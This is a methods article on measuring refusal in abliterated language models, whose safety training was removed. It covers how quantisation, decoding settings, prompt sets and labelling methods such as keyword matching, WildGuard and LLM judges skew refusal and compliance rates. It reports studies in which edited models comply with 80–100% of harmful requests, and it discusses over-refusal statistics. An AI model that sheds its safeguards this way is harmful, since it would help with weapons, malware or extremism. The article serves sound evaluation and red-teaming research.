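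An earlier pilot had a different problem. It compared an original model with a variant, each compressed to 4 bits by a different program. The results suggested that abliteration removes doubt, because the variant rarely reported low confidence. In the uncompressed Gemma models, however, the share of decisions with a stated confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% in the original to 30% in the variant. The pilot's bets were also unstable. Five samples of the same decision disagreed in 45% of cases, compared with 5–9% in the clean study.

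Fafuła blames the mismatched compression for the pilot's finding. This is plausible, but the pair also had a patched template and a transplanted internal component, and no run isolated any one of these. Fafuła also concludes that such errors are "the rule, not the exception" in studies of community models. Two errors in one research programme can't establish how common such errors are, although Young's missing configuration line is a third case from separate work. Still, matching model names and prompts on paper did not guarantee that the two models received the same text, and the fault was visible only in the rendered input.

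### Sampling and output length

At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one, while sampling draws at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens come up. Greedy decoding makes a test easier to repeat, but it can miss answers that users would get by sampling. Young, who decoded greedily, cites an extreme case in which changing only the decoding settings raised the rate of misaligned responses in 11 open models from 0% to over 95%. Comparing a variant tested greedily with an original tested at temperature 1 is therefore unfair. With sampling, one response per prompt is also a weak measurement, because even in Fafuła's clean study the models did not always make the same bet when given identical input.

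An output limit tends to cut off more of a variant's responses than its original's, because compliant answers tend to be longer than refusals. Young stopped every response at 512 tokens. On harmful prompts, 11–35% of each original's responses hit the limit, compared with 18–88% for the variants. To test whether length affected the labels, Young cut the responses to 256 tokens and ran the judge models again. The refusal rate assigned by WildGuard, a publicly available judge model, rose by only 0.6 points across 42 variants, but by up to 5.1 points for a single model. A second classifier, which looks for harmful compliance, labelled fewer responses as harmful, by up to 9.3 points for a single model. A short limit can therefore make a variant look safer than it is, and it can also lower benchmark scores by cutting off answers.

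### What quantisation does to refusals and ability

If quantisation always reduced refusals by a similar amount, testers could correct for it. The measurements from 2026 rule that out.

*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a set designed to detect over-refusal. The average refusal rate barely changed, from 18.6% at 16 bits to 19.1% at 4 bits, but some individual models changed much more. At 4 bits, the refusal rate rose by 22.4 percentage points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. At 8 bits, the largest change was 3.6 points, and no change was statistically significant.

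Refusal rates changed less in somewhat larger models, but still in both directions. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), 4-bit quantisation lowered Qwen3-4B's refusal rate by 8.6 percentage points and raised Llama-3.2-3B's by 5.7 on harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). Llama's refusal rate hardly changed on plainly worded harmless requests, so a tester who used only those would have missed the increase. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression sometimes weakened refusal and sometimes strengthened it.

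Capability scores don't show whether refusals will increase or decrease. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise* measured capability by the probability each compressed model assigned to the 16-bit model's own harmless replies, and found that losses on this measure did not explain the changes in refusal. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy better than any other model on one medical exam at 4 bits, yet its refusal rate on a medical safety test fell the most, by 17.8%.

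None of the models behind these figures had been altered to refuse less, and most are small. A variant has few refusals left to lose, so quantisation may affect it differently. This is another reason a correction estimated on the original can't simply be applied to the variant.

### Why a redistribution cannot inherit its source's scores

A redistributor who compresses a variant may copy its model card, including the test results, even though the compressed files contain different weights. Compressed copies outnumber variants, so this is probably the most common way that untested models get listed with scores.

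The copy will usually work, but not always. Patodiya tested all 305 quantised and 16-bit files in the official Ollama library that met the study's criteria, which included the ability to write code and a size of at most 8 gigabytes. Seven solved no more than 6 of 164 programming tasks, although higher-precision files of the same models worked. All seven were compressed to roughly 2 or 3 bits and came from models with at most 4 billion parameters. Patodiya rebuilt five of them from the developers' weights, and every rebuild matched the library's file tensor for tensor, so the compression recipe itself had ruined those five.

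Even files with the same stated compression level can perform differently. Some quantisation programs can use an importance matrix, a set of statistics collected by running the model on sample text, to decide where rounding errors matter most. The library's files of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B were made without one. When Patodiya added one and kept everything else the same, scores at three compression levels rose from 0 to between 76 and 113 of 164 tasks. The names of the levels can also be misleading. In the smallest model of that family, files labelled 2-bit and 3-bit used 5.4 to 5.9 bits per weight because the model's dimensions didn't fit the intended format.

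Patodiya's study covered ordinary models and tested only programming, so it gives no failure rate for compressed variants, but its results suggest that outright failure is unlikely at 4 bits and above. The subtler shifts in refusal described earlier can still occur at those precisions, and a redistributor can detect them only by rerunning the refusal test on the compressed file.

### A variant at 4 bits against an original at 16 bits

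Suppose a maker tests a variant at 4 bits and compares the results with the original's at 16 bits. The original refused 80% of the harmful prompts and solved 78% of a set of problems. The variant refused 12% and solved 70%. The maker reports in the model card that removing refusals lowered ability by 8 points, but compression to 4 bits could account for some or all of that loss.

A control run of the original model at 4 bits separates the effects of modification from those of compression. The maker should compress the original with the same program, level and importance matrix as the variant, then test it with the same template and settings. The table gives invented results for this run and for the variant at 16 bits.

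| Precision | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 80% refused, 78% solved | 10% refused, 77% solved |
| 4 bits | 74% refused, 73% solved | 12% refused, 70% solved |

At 4 bits the original solves 73% of the problems and the variant 70%, so the alteration accounts for 3 points of the 8-point drop and compression for the other 5. Compression alone also removed some of the original's refusals, so the alteration reduces refusals by 62 points rather than the apparent 68.

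Testing the variant at 16 bits as well shows whether the alteration lowers the score equally at both precisions. In this example, the score drops 1 point at 16 bits and 3 at 4 bits. If that difference is larger than chance would explain, it would suggest that the edit made the model more sensitive to rounding. A maker who publishes only 4-bit files can skip the 16-bit run if they limit the claim on the model card to 4 bits. The same applies to a tester whose hardware can't hold the original at 16 bits, since running both models at 4 bits still gives a fair comparison.

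## Choosing prompts for a refusal test

Two testers can run the same model files with the same settings and still report very different refusal rates because they used different prompts. A refusal rate is the share of requests in a particular set that the model refuses, so readers need to know what the set contains to interpret the rate.

### Refusal rate and over-refusal

Most reports on modified models give the refusal rate on harmful prompts. If a variant declines 30 of 300 requests for help with crimes, its refusal rate is 10%. Some studies instead report a compliance rate, the share of prompts that the model answers. The two rates add up to 100% only if the tester classifies every response as either a refusal or an answer, and testers disagree about how to classify vague, partial and garbled responses.

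At least one vendor uses "refusal rate" differently. *Does abliteration ruin model quality?*, an undated method page from a company that offers abliterated models through an API, defines it as the percentage of benign prompts that a model refuses. The company claims that abliteration lowers this rate from 30–60% to under 5%. A reader who assumed the prompts were harmful would mistake this drop for a measure of how much safety training was removed. The page lists a separate "harmful compliance rate" for that, but gives no value.

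Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. For example, a cautious model may decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because "kill" also appears in threats. Low over-refusal is desirable in any model, so a refusal rate under 5% on harmless prompts doesn't show that refusal was removed. An unmodified model that rarely mistakes harmless requests for harmful ones could have the same rate.

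The vendor's starting range of 30–60% is also surprisingly high. The small unmodified models in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations* refused 18.6% of harmless prompts on average, and those prompts came from a set designed to provoke over-refusal. The vendor mentions only a "custom refusal eval set", which may include requests that other testers would class as harmful. The vendor also lists a "false-positive refusal rate" for benign prompts that a model incorrectly refuses, with a stricter target of under 2%, but doesn't explain how this differs from the first measure.

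A test of a modified model needs harmful prompts to measure how much refusal the modification removed, and harmless prompts to check whether it reduced over-refusal.

### The main public sets

Testers usually start from a public set of prompts. One of the oldest still in common use is AdvBench, published in 2023 with a study of automated jailbreaks. It has 520 short harmful instructions, but many are near-duplicates, so it provides far fewer than 520 independent tests. A bigger drawback for refusal tests is that people also use it to make modified models. The harmful prompts Young used to make and select edits came from a public derivative of AdvBench.

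HarmBench covers a wider range of harms. Besides ordinary harmful requests, it includes requests to reproduce copyrighted text and requests that refer to an accompanying passage. Two tests that both use HarmBench can therefore share only some prompts. For example, Microsoft ran 320 HarmBench queries, while Young ran 159 from the part called "standard".

JailbreakBench pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar topics, which makes it convenient for measuring refusal rates on both. It is small, however, and some of its harmful requests come from AdvBench and HarmBench. StrongREJECT has 313 harmful questions specific enough for a tester to distinguish a useful answer from an empty one. Some of these also come from earlier sets.

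XSTest is the usual choice for measuring over-refusal. It contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Its prompts are short and plainly worded, so they can miss changes that appear only with other wording, as with the compressed Llama-3.2-3B described earlier.

SORRY-Bench spreads about 450 unsafe requests evenly over about 45 narrow topics, so that popular topics such as hacking don't dominate the total. With about ten prompts per topic, one response changes a topic's refusal rate by about 10 percentage points, so the scores for individual topics are imprecise.

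Because these sets are public, developers can train newer models to refuse their prompts. Young raises this possibility for the newer releases in the study. Such a model would refuse benchmark prompts more often than new requests on the same subjects, so a tester who relied on the benchmark would overestimate how often the unmodified model refuses. Private prompts, such as those behind the UGI leaderboard, avoid this problem, but outsiders can't inspect them.

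### A test built from several sets

The most thorough test of edited models so far combines most of these sets. Young wanted to know whether removing refusals has become harder in newer models, and compared an older and a newer release in each of five pairs:

| Pair | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-32B (September 2024) | Qwen3.8-27B (August 2026) |
| Gemma | Gemma 2 27B (June 2024) | Gemma 4 31B (April 2026) |
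| OLMo | OLMo 2 32B (March 2025) | Olmo 3.1 32B (December 2025) |
| Mistral Small | Mistral Small 2409 (September 2024) | Mistral Small 3.2 (June 2025) |
| Small pair | Qwen2.5-7B (September 2024) | Qwen3.5-4B (February 2026) |

Young altered each of the eight larger models with four methods and each of the two small ones with five, which gave 42 variants. One method in each group fits its edit by optimisation, while the others suppress one or more estimated refusal directions. All the methods used the same prompts, nominal search budget and rule for choosing the final edit. Young also tested the ten originals, eight variants that other people had published, four made with a corrected version of one method, and ten from repeat runs on the small pair, bringing the total to 74 models.

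Every model then responded once to each of 1,322 prompts, with the same decoding settings and output limit, and the same judge models labelled the responses. The prompts came from four public sets and a bank of malicious-code requests that Young compiled from public collections.

| Source | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts also found in the dataset used for editing |
|---|---|---|---|
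| JailbreakBench | 100 | 100 | 17 |
| XSTest | 200 | 250 | 0 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0 | 26 |
| HarmBench, standard part | 159 | 0 | 1 |
| Malicious-code bank | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 972 | 350 | 44 |

Young finalized this list before generating any responses, so the results could not influence the choice of prompts. However, Young did not preregister the study and added some analyses after seeing the results, including the breakdown by prompt source discussed below.

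Refusal was not always harder to remove from the newer model in a pair. After edits based on refusal directions, the newer model's refusal rate on harmful prompts ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. With the optimisation-based method, the range was from 26 points below to 34 points above. Young ran that method only once on each of the larger models, and repeat runs on the small pair showed that a single run can be quite inaccurate.

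### Overlap with the prompts behind an edit

An automated tool uses some prompts to make its edits and others, called development prompts, to choose among them. The tool picks the edit that does best on the development prompts, so testing how the variant handles new requests requires held-out prompts, which were not used to make or choose the edit.

A benchmark with a different name can still contain prompts used to edit the model, because the sets borrow from one another. Of the 44 overlapping prompts that Young flagged, 36 matched the editing dataset exactly and 8 approximately. Overlapping prompts make up less than 5% of the 972 harmful prompts, but 17% of those from JailbreakBench. A maker who edits a model with AdvBench prompts and reports only a JailbreakBench score would be testing it partly on the same or similar prompts.

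Young ran the analysis with and without the 44 flagged prompts. Without them, two of the 21 comparisons between older and newer models lost statistical significance, and both differences had been under 5 points. The overlap therefore had little effect in this study, though it could matter more in a smaller test.

Removing matches also doesn't make the remaining prompts a random sample of what users ask. Across Young's 42 variants, refusals on the development prompts correlated fairly well with those on the held-out prompts (0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings). But the method with the fewest refusals on the development prompts also had the fewest on the held-out prompts in only 7 of 12 cases. Part of this disagreement may come from labelling, since the tool counted keywords for the development prompts, while a judge model labelled the held-out responses.

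### A result that depends on the source of the prompts

In the Gemma pair, the choice of prompts determined which model appeared to resist editing better. After direction-based edits, the newer model refused 49.3 percentage points more of the malicious-code requests than the older one, but 6.8 points fewer of the prompts from the public sets. Young's results for all five pairs show how much the source of the prompts can matter, even for the original models. A plus sign means the newer model refused more.

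| Pair | Originals, public sets | Originals, malicious code | After direction-based edits, public sets | After direction-based edits, malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +5.3 | +43.2 | +11.0 | +9.4 |
| Gemma | −5.7 | +27.0 | −6.8 | +49.3 |
| OLMo | −0.3 | +5.0 | +45.2 | +4.8 |
| Mistral Small | +20.5 | +8.0 | −1.6 | +0.2 |
| Small pair | +9.5 | +43.0 | +20.2 | +5.9 |

Over all 972 prompts, the newer edited Gemma model refused 4.7 points more often than the older one. That average describes neither group of prompts well, and it depends on how many prompts from each group Young included. Malicious-code requests made up about 21% of the harmful prompts. If they had made up 12%, the differences in the two groups would have cancelled out, and a smaller share would have made the newer model look easier to edit.

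The claim that the newer Gemma is harder to edit also has a weakness unrelated to the prompts, because it rests largely on one failed edit. One of the three direction-based methods left Gemma 4's refusal rate about the same as the original model's. Excluding that method changes the overall difference from +4.7 to −1.1 points.

Small differences in the malicious-code column also need careful interpretation. Many edited models refused none of those requests, and when both models in a pair have refusal rates close to zero, they can't differ by much. This is probably why the OLMo pair differed by 45.2 points on the public sets but only 4.8 on malicious code.

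The malicious-code bank is not necessarily a better or worse test than the public sets. Young compiled it, and the preprint describing it has not gone through peer review, but it covers a kind of misuse that a general benchmark can easily underrepresent. A single total hides disagreement between sources, so a tester who combines them should also report each one separately.

Results were much more consistent on the harmless prompts, where over-refusal fell significantly in 41 of the 42 variants. The exception was the failed Gemma 4 edit. This supports the claim that such edits reduce over-refusal, at least on prompts chosen to provoke it, since 250 of the 350 harmless prompts came from XSTest, which was written for that purpose. But the same 41 variants also refused fewer harmful requests than their original models, so the edits did not remove only mistaken refusals.

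### Two compliance rates that cannot correct each other

Differences between prompt sets also make it hard to combine published averages. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) catalogued 8,608 repositories, but its compliance rates come from tests of only 20 variants and 5 originals. In the preprint, the originals complied with 18.8% of unsafe requests and the variants with 74.1%. In the peer-reviewed version a month later, the figures were 19.2% and 80.0%. That version used a different judge model, which may explain the change. Anyone citing the later figures should also check Sokhansanj's two-page notice about the article, which the journal published in January 2026.

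Sokhansanj had the model DeepSeek R1 draft the prompts, then revised them by hand. The final set has 50 prompts, on subjects such as harmful instructions, stereotyping, misinformation and breaches of European or Chinese regulations. It excludes AdvBench and other well-known benchmarks because makers may have used those to create the variants. This is a sensible precaution, but the set is small enough that each response shifts a model's score by 2 points.

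The average also depends on the mix of subjects in the prompt set, because compliance rose by different amounts for different kinds of request. In the preprint, compliance with harmful instructions rose from near zero in the original models to over 75% in the variants, while compliance with prompts about bias started higher and rose the least. Among the prompts based on Chinese rules, compliance rose by 80 points for commercial fraud but by only 20 for social stability.

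The choice of models also affects the results. Sokhansanj chose the leading candidate from each model family, favouring large and recent models. The variants in the preprint have 14 to 70 billion parameters, although the most common size in the catalogue is about 8 billion. The test included only five originals, so most variants had no unmodified counterpart, and the difference between the averages for variants and originals is not the average effect of modifying a model.

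Alice, the AI security company, reported much higher compliance in *One Pass to Break Them All* (Orr, 2026). Orr used a single tool to edit five safety-trained models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and gave each model 110 harmful requests before and after editing: 20 each on biological weapons, chemical weapons, malware, phishing and violent extremism, and 10 on child exploitation. Overall compliance rose from 5.8% to 98.0%, and ranged from 96% to 100% across the edited models.

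Sokhansanj counted partial answers as compliance, while Orr counted them as refusals. This difference can't explain why Orr found a higher compliance rate, 98% compared with 80%, because Orr's rule is stricter. If Sokhansanj had used it, the rate for the variants would have stayed at 80% or fallen.

The remaining explanations are differences in the prompts, models and test conditions, and the published averages don't separate their effects. Orr wrote direct requests and avoided borderline cases, while Sokhansanj included subjects on which even the original models often complied. Orr edited all the models with the same tool, but Sokhansanj tested published variants that different people had made using different methods. Orr also used deterministic decoding, and Sokhansanj used sampling. The gap between 98% and 80% is therefore not evidence that the 80% is too low or that Alice exaggerated.

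Alice and Young both tested the unmodified Mistral Small 3.2, which gives a rough idea of how much the test itself affects the refusal rate. The model refused 90.0% of Orr's prompts and 73.6% of Young's harmful ones. Both ran it at 16 bits with deterministic decoding and a 512-token limit. Young added a short system prompt and used a different judge, so the prompts may not account for the whole 16-point difference. But a reader who compared one study's figure for the original with the other's figure for a variant would attribute all of this difference to the edit.

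Orr's prompts are also better at detecting that refusals are gone than at ranking variants. The best and worst of the five edited models differed by four responses out of 110. When nearly every variant scores close to 100%, the scores give a buyer or auditor little reason to prefer one to another. The set can still distinguish less complete alterations. Orr's control, a model that its makers had trained to have no safety restrictions, refused 47 of the 110 requests before Orr edited it.

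### Prompts for one kind of misuse

General benchmarks include only a few questions on any one kind of misuse, so some organisations write their own. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, describes the pilot of its terrorism benchmark in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal from the US Military Academy at West Point. The organisation's specialists listed 152 ways terrorists could misuse AI, and the pilot tested 26 of them. It collected nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight.

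The pilot tested each request with three different stated purposes: an explicit wish to cause harm, no particular purpose, and research. Changing the purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, although the technical content stayed the same. The average for such a test therefore depends partly on how many prompts state a harmful purpose. Some of Orr's prompts state one outright, which may help explain why Alice's originals refused so often.

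Refusal rates also varied widely by subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. A benchmark of mainly weapons questions would have missed this weakness. In another 15% of responses, models warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it anyway, which some testers would count as refusals and others as compliance.

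Two of the 27 models were community variants whose makers had removed the safety training. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. These figures fall on either side of Orr's 98%, but the prompts differ so much that the similarity only weakly supports either result.

The pilot also has too few responses from each model to show that one is safer than another on a particular subject, though it has enough to reveal broad patterns. Its nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models average about 92 per model, or three to four for each type of misuse if Tech Against Terrorism spread them evenly.

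Hadley calls every figure in the pilot a lower bound because the testers never rephrased a request or retried after a refusal. This is reasonable for estimating what a persistent user could get from a model that still refuses. It is less convincing for the overall averages, which would fall if more of the prompts stated a harmful purpose.

### Other languages and longer conversations

Most of the public sets described above are in English. SORRY-Bench includes some translated prompts. The tests by Perplexity and Microsoft covered several languages, but only the political topics that DeepSeek-R1 avoids. Sokhansanj labelled prompts by region rather than language, so a request about Chinese regulations can be written in English. The Tech Against Terrorism pilot left comparisons between languages to later versions.

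An edit made with English prompts may not have the same effect in another language. Young cites work in which bias that depended on the script of the text survived abliteration. A refusal rate measured only in English therefore supports a claim about English only. For tests in other languages, a speaker of each language needs to check that the translated prompts keep their meaning, because a literal translation can turn a clear request into an odd one.

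The lack of longer conversations is an even larger gap. In Young's study and the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, each prompt was a single message with one reply. Real users can ask again, explain themselves or break a request into parts. A model may then answer a request it first refused, or a variant that answered the first message may refuse a more detailed follow-up. The pilot also excluded jailbreaks and tool use. CTC Sentinel lists multi-turn conversations among the planned additions to the benchmark.

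Conversations of several messages are hard to test fairly because the original model and its variant will often reply differently to the first message, and a natural second message depends on that reply. A tester can write all the user's messages in advance, which gives both models the same messages but may produce conversations that make little sense after a refusal. The tester can instead have another language model play the user, which makes the conversations more natural. But the two models then no longer face the same test, and a persistent simulated user could account for some of the difference in their refusal rates.

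## Classifying responses as refusal or compliance

A tester has to decide which of a model's responses are refusals. Young tested eight variants published by others and labelled the same responses in two ways. Searching for refusal phrases gave a combined refusal rate of 22.9%, while a judge model's labels gave 6.4%.

### Responses that are hard to label

Outright refusals and full answers are easy to tell apart, but many responses fall in between. The table shows four invented responses to a harmless request for help sharpening a kitchen knife, which an overcautious model might refuse.

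| Response | Type | Keyword matching | Substantial-content rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hold the blade at about 20 degrees and draw it along the stone, ten strokes a side. I cannot recommend letting children try this." | Late disclaimer | Refusal | Compliance |
| "Knife care has a long history, and many cooks find it rewarding to learn about." | Polite evasion | Compliance | Refusal |
| (no text) | Empty answer | Depends on the program | Refusal |
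| "You need a whetstone and some water. Soak the stone first, then" | Partial answer | Compliance | Depends on the labeller |

The last column applies a rule from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024). A response counts as compliance if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it also apologises or warns. Every other response counts as a refusal, including one that begins with "Sure" but offers no help.

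The abliteration tool in Young's study counts an empty response as a refusal, but Young's own breakdown of outcomes puts it in a separate class of degenerate responses, which count as not refused. A variant so damaged that it returned only empty responses would therefore have a refusal rate of 100% under the first convention and 0% under the second.

Even people have to use judgement to classify partial answers, because the rule doesn't say how much content is substantial. Sokhansanj and Orr, who reported widely different compliance rates, made opposite choices about such answers.

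### Keyword matching

A keyword matcher typically converts each response to lower case, strips the formatting and looks for phrases from a fixed list. The list in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) includes "sorry", "i cannot", "as an ai" and "unethical". Keyword matching needs very little computation and always gives the same result for the same text, so it suits automated tools that have to label many responses. In Young's 2026 study, for example, each search for an edit tried 100 candidates and checked 100 responses from each.

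Keyword matching makes errors in both directions. It marks the late disclaimer in the table as a refusal although the answer is complete, and it misses the polite evasion because that response contains none of the listed phrases. A list that includes "illegal" would also flag a helpful answer that says something is legal in one country and illegal in another. Young's 2025 comparison therefore treats keyword refusal rates as rough proxies.

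Two keyword counts may not be comparable. Lin and colleagues searched for 227 phrases, while the tool in Young's 2026 study searches for 33. A longer list catches more refusals but also more disclaimers. The tool also searches only the first 100 tokens of a response, so a tester who runs the same list over the whole response will find more matches.

Keyword matching did badly in two comparisons with human labels. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), three experts labelled 200 responses to jailbreak prompts, and a phrase-based rule matched their labels on only 56.0%. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), keyword matching gave the same label as the majority of three experts on 62 of 100 responses. The published error rates imply that, of the 100 responses, the experts judged 62 to be failed jailbreaks, and keyword matching counted 33 of those as successes.

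Part of this error arises because the experts judged whether a response was harmful, while a keyword matcher detects refusal phrases. An evasive or irrelevant reply may contain no refusal phrase and still be harmless.

Other results are more favorable to keyword matching. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) tested prefix matching, a related method that checks how a response begins, on human-labelled responses from HarmBench. Prefix matching had an F1 score of 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a high score means that a method finds most of the successful jailbreaks and raises few false alarms. The paper's own, much more elaborate method scored between 0.54 and 0.79, depending on the language model it used. Young also cites a comparison of six unmodified models in which refusal rates from keyword matching differed from those of a GPT-4 judge by 0.2 to 5.5 percentage points. Keyword matching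 can therefore give a reasonable overall refusal rate for an unmodified model, but this is weak evidence that it will do so after the model is edited.

### Trained classifiers

Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples to recognise refusals or harmful content. Some are small networks that output only a label. Others, such as WildGuard, are fine-tuned language models. WildGuard takes the request and the response as input and labels whether the request is harmful, whether the response refuses, and whether the response is harmful. The HarmBench classifier labels only whether the response shows the harmful behaviour requested, so its output can't be read as a refusal rate.

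These classifiers need a graphics processor but take little computing time. Young recorded 2.9 hours of judging on a single processor for nearly 98,000 responses, each labelled by five classifiers. Generating the responses and running the capability tests took far longer. Xie and colleagues report that a fine-tuned judge labels one model's responses to their 440 prompts in about 10 seconds. Computing time is therefore a poor reason for a maker who could run the variant to publish only keyword counts.

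Accuracy varies considerably between classifiers. On the 200 expert-labelled responses in *JailbreakBench*, the HarmBench classifier matched the expert labels on 78.3%, Meta's Llama Guard on 72.0%, and its successor, Llama Guard 2, on 87.7%.

Classifiers make some errors because they can process only a limited amount of text. The two smallest classifiers in Young's study accept at most 512 tokens, and Young also shortened responses for the HarmBench classifier. Unfamiliar styles of writing also cause errors. Young cites work in which rewriting harmful responses as stories raised WildGuard's miss rate from 2% to 12% and the HarmBench classifier's from 12% to 36%. An edited model may likewise write in ways that were rare in a classifier's training data.

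WildGuard also appears to miss refusals. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared WildGuard's labels with human labels and found that WildGuard often marked refusals as compliance but rarely marked compliance as refusal. Refusal rates measured with WildGuard may therefore be too low. The audited responses did not come from abliterated variants, so the size of the error can't be used to correct a variant's score.

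### General-purpose models as judges

A tester can also give a general-purpose language model the request, the response and written instructions for labelling. Nous Research did this with Sonnet 4 for its RefusalBench. This method needs no training data, and the tester can change the definition of refusal by rewriting the instructions. It usually costs more per response than a small classifier, because a much larger model processes every request and response.

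In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 92% of responses, while keyword matching agreed on 62%. Nearly all the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Both methods missed 13.2% of the responses the experts considered harmful (about 5 of 38).

A large model can still be a poor judge, though. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* gave several language models a plain judging task on responses from StrongREJECT, about a fifth of which were successful jailbreaks. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.58. A judge that scores 0.07 is almost useless for finding successful jailbreaks, even if it labels most of the unsuccessful ones correctly. Readers of a model card therefore learn little from "labelled by an LLM judge" unless the card also names the judge model and gives the instructions it received.

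The exact version of the judge also matters. A company can withdraw a closed model, after which nobody can repeat the labelling. *JailbreakBench* chose the open-weight Llama-3-70B as its judge for this reason, after finding it comparable to GPT-4. Compression can change a judge's labels, although the effect may be small. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), the HarmBench classifier run at 4 bits reproduced 98.7% of the published labels on 596 responses, so about eight changed.

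### Human labelling

Automatic labels need checking against human ones. People can recognise evasive or empty responses that no phrase list covers, but they work slowly and must read harmful text. For technical subjects, they may also need specialist knowledge to tell a real answer from confident nonsense.

Even experts disagree about some responses. Agreement was about 95% among the three experts in *JailbreakBench* and 93% in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. The majority label of three people settles such cases for scoring, but a published rate should not appear more precise than the labels are.

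Written instructions help only if they cover borderline cases in advance. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* labelled responses as refusal, harmful compliance, non-harmful compliance or incoherent. Its final instructions count a response as a refusal if it keeps the framing of the request but leaves out the content. The paper discloses that this clause was added after a first round of labelling. This disclosure is useful because a rule written after seeing the labels can favour one result, even unintentionally.

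Labellers should also not see the automatic judge's labels. In the same study's pilot, the people who resolved disagreements already knew the judge's overall accuracy but had not seen its label for any individual response.

### Cohen's kappa

The share of responses on which two methods agree can be misleading. If a variant refuses 5% of requests, a method that labels everything as compliance will agree with a perfect judge 95% of the time without detecting a single refusal. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

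kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each method kept its overall refusal rate but assigned its labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Suppose a keyword matcher and a judge model label the same 100 responses:

| | Judge: refusal | Judge: compliance | Total |
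|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords: refusal | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Keywords: compliance | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The methods agree on 6 + 76 = 82 responses, so observed agreement is 0.82. By chance, both would label a response "refusal" 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 of the time and "compliance" 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 of the time, so chance agreement is 0.74. Kappa is (0.82 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74), or about 0.31. Although the methods agree on 82% of responses, they mostly label different responses as refusals.

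Kappa also depends on how common refusals are. If both methods labelled half of the responses as refusals and still agreed on 82%, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.64. Kappas are therefore hard to compare between models that rarely refuse and models that often do, so a report should also give the raw agreement and the refusal rate from each method.

In the pilot of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, human annotators reached a kappa of 0.757 on whether a response was a refusal. This gives a rough idea of how closely careful people agree on difficult material.

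Young cites kappas measured against human labels for several automatic methods: 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.53 for the HarmBench classifier, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for fine-tuned language models. These figures come from Xie and colleagues, who compared judge designs using more than 7,000 human judgements of responses to unsafe requests.

Other data support the low score for keywords. The error rates in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* imply a kappa of about 0.29 for keywords and 0.83 for GPT-4. The gap between WildGuard and the fine-tuned judges may partly reflect different definitions of refusal, because Xie and colleagues fine-tuned their best judges on human annotations that followed their own definition, whereas WildGuard's developers trained it separately. A tester with another definition might see less benefit from switching from WildGuard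 to those judges.

### Keywords and judges on edited models

Young's 2026 study is the largest comparison of keyword and judge labels on abliterated models. Young expected keyword labels to undercount refusals, because the tool favours edits that avoid the listed phrases, whether or not the model gives a real answer. An earlier, unreviewed report from a practitioner had described such an undercount, with 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts by keyword and more than 33 according to a language model.

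The prediction failed. Across the 42 variants that Young made, searching the first 100 tokens for keywords gave an average refusal rate only 0.5 percentage points above WildGuard's (95% interval −1.0 to +1.9). For individual variants, however, the two rates differed by an average of 7.0 points in one direction or the other. The difference was statistically significant for 25 variants. The keyword rate was higher for 14 of these and lower for 11.

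The average is near-perfect because two large errors cancel out. The keyword rate was 10.4 points below WildGuard's for responses that ended before the 512-token limit and 11.0 points above it for those cut off at the limit, and the two groups were almost the same size. A variant could therefore look better by keywords than by WildGuard if it tends to write short replies, and worse if it tends to write long ones.

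On full responses, the keyword matcher counted 8.4 points more refusals than WildGuard. Nearly all of the gap came from responses that reached the limit, where it was 17.7 points. Young attributes this to safety warnings that edited models often add late in long answers. The keyword matcher counts answers with these warnings as refusals, while WildGuard counts them as compliance.

The table gives the results for full responses. Raw agreement is calculated from Young's counts of responses that only one of the two methods labelled a refusal.

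| Models | Keywords | WildGuard | Difference (points) | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 originals | 82.8% | 80.2% | +2.6 | 92% | 0.73 |
| 42 variants made by Young | 39.9% | 31.5% | +8.4 | 72% | 0.39 |
| 8 variants published by others | 22.9% | 6.4% | +16.5 | 79% | 0.18 |

The two methods agreed less often on edited models. Raw agreement fell by 20 points, and kappa fell from 0.73 to 0.39. The fall in kappa is not a side effect of refusals becoming rare, because the labels were, if anything, more evenly split after the edits. WildGuard labelled about 80% of the original models' responses as refusals, compared with 32% of those from Young's variants.

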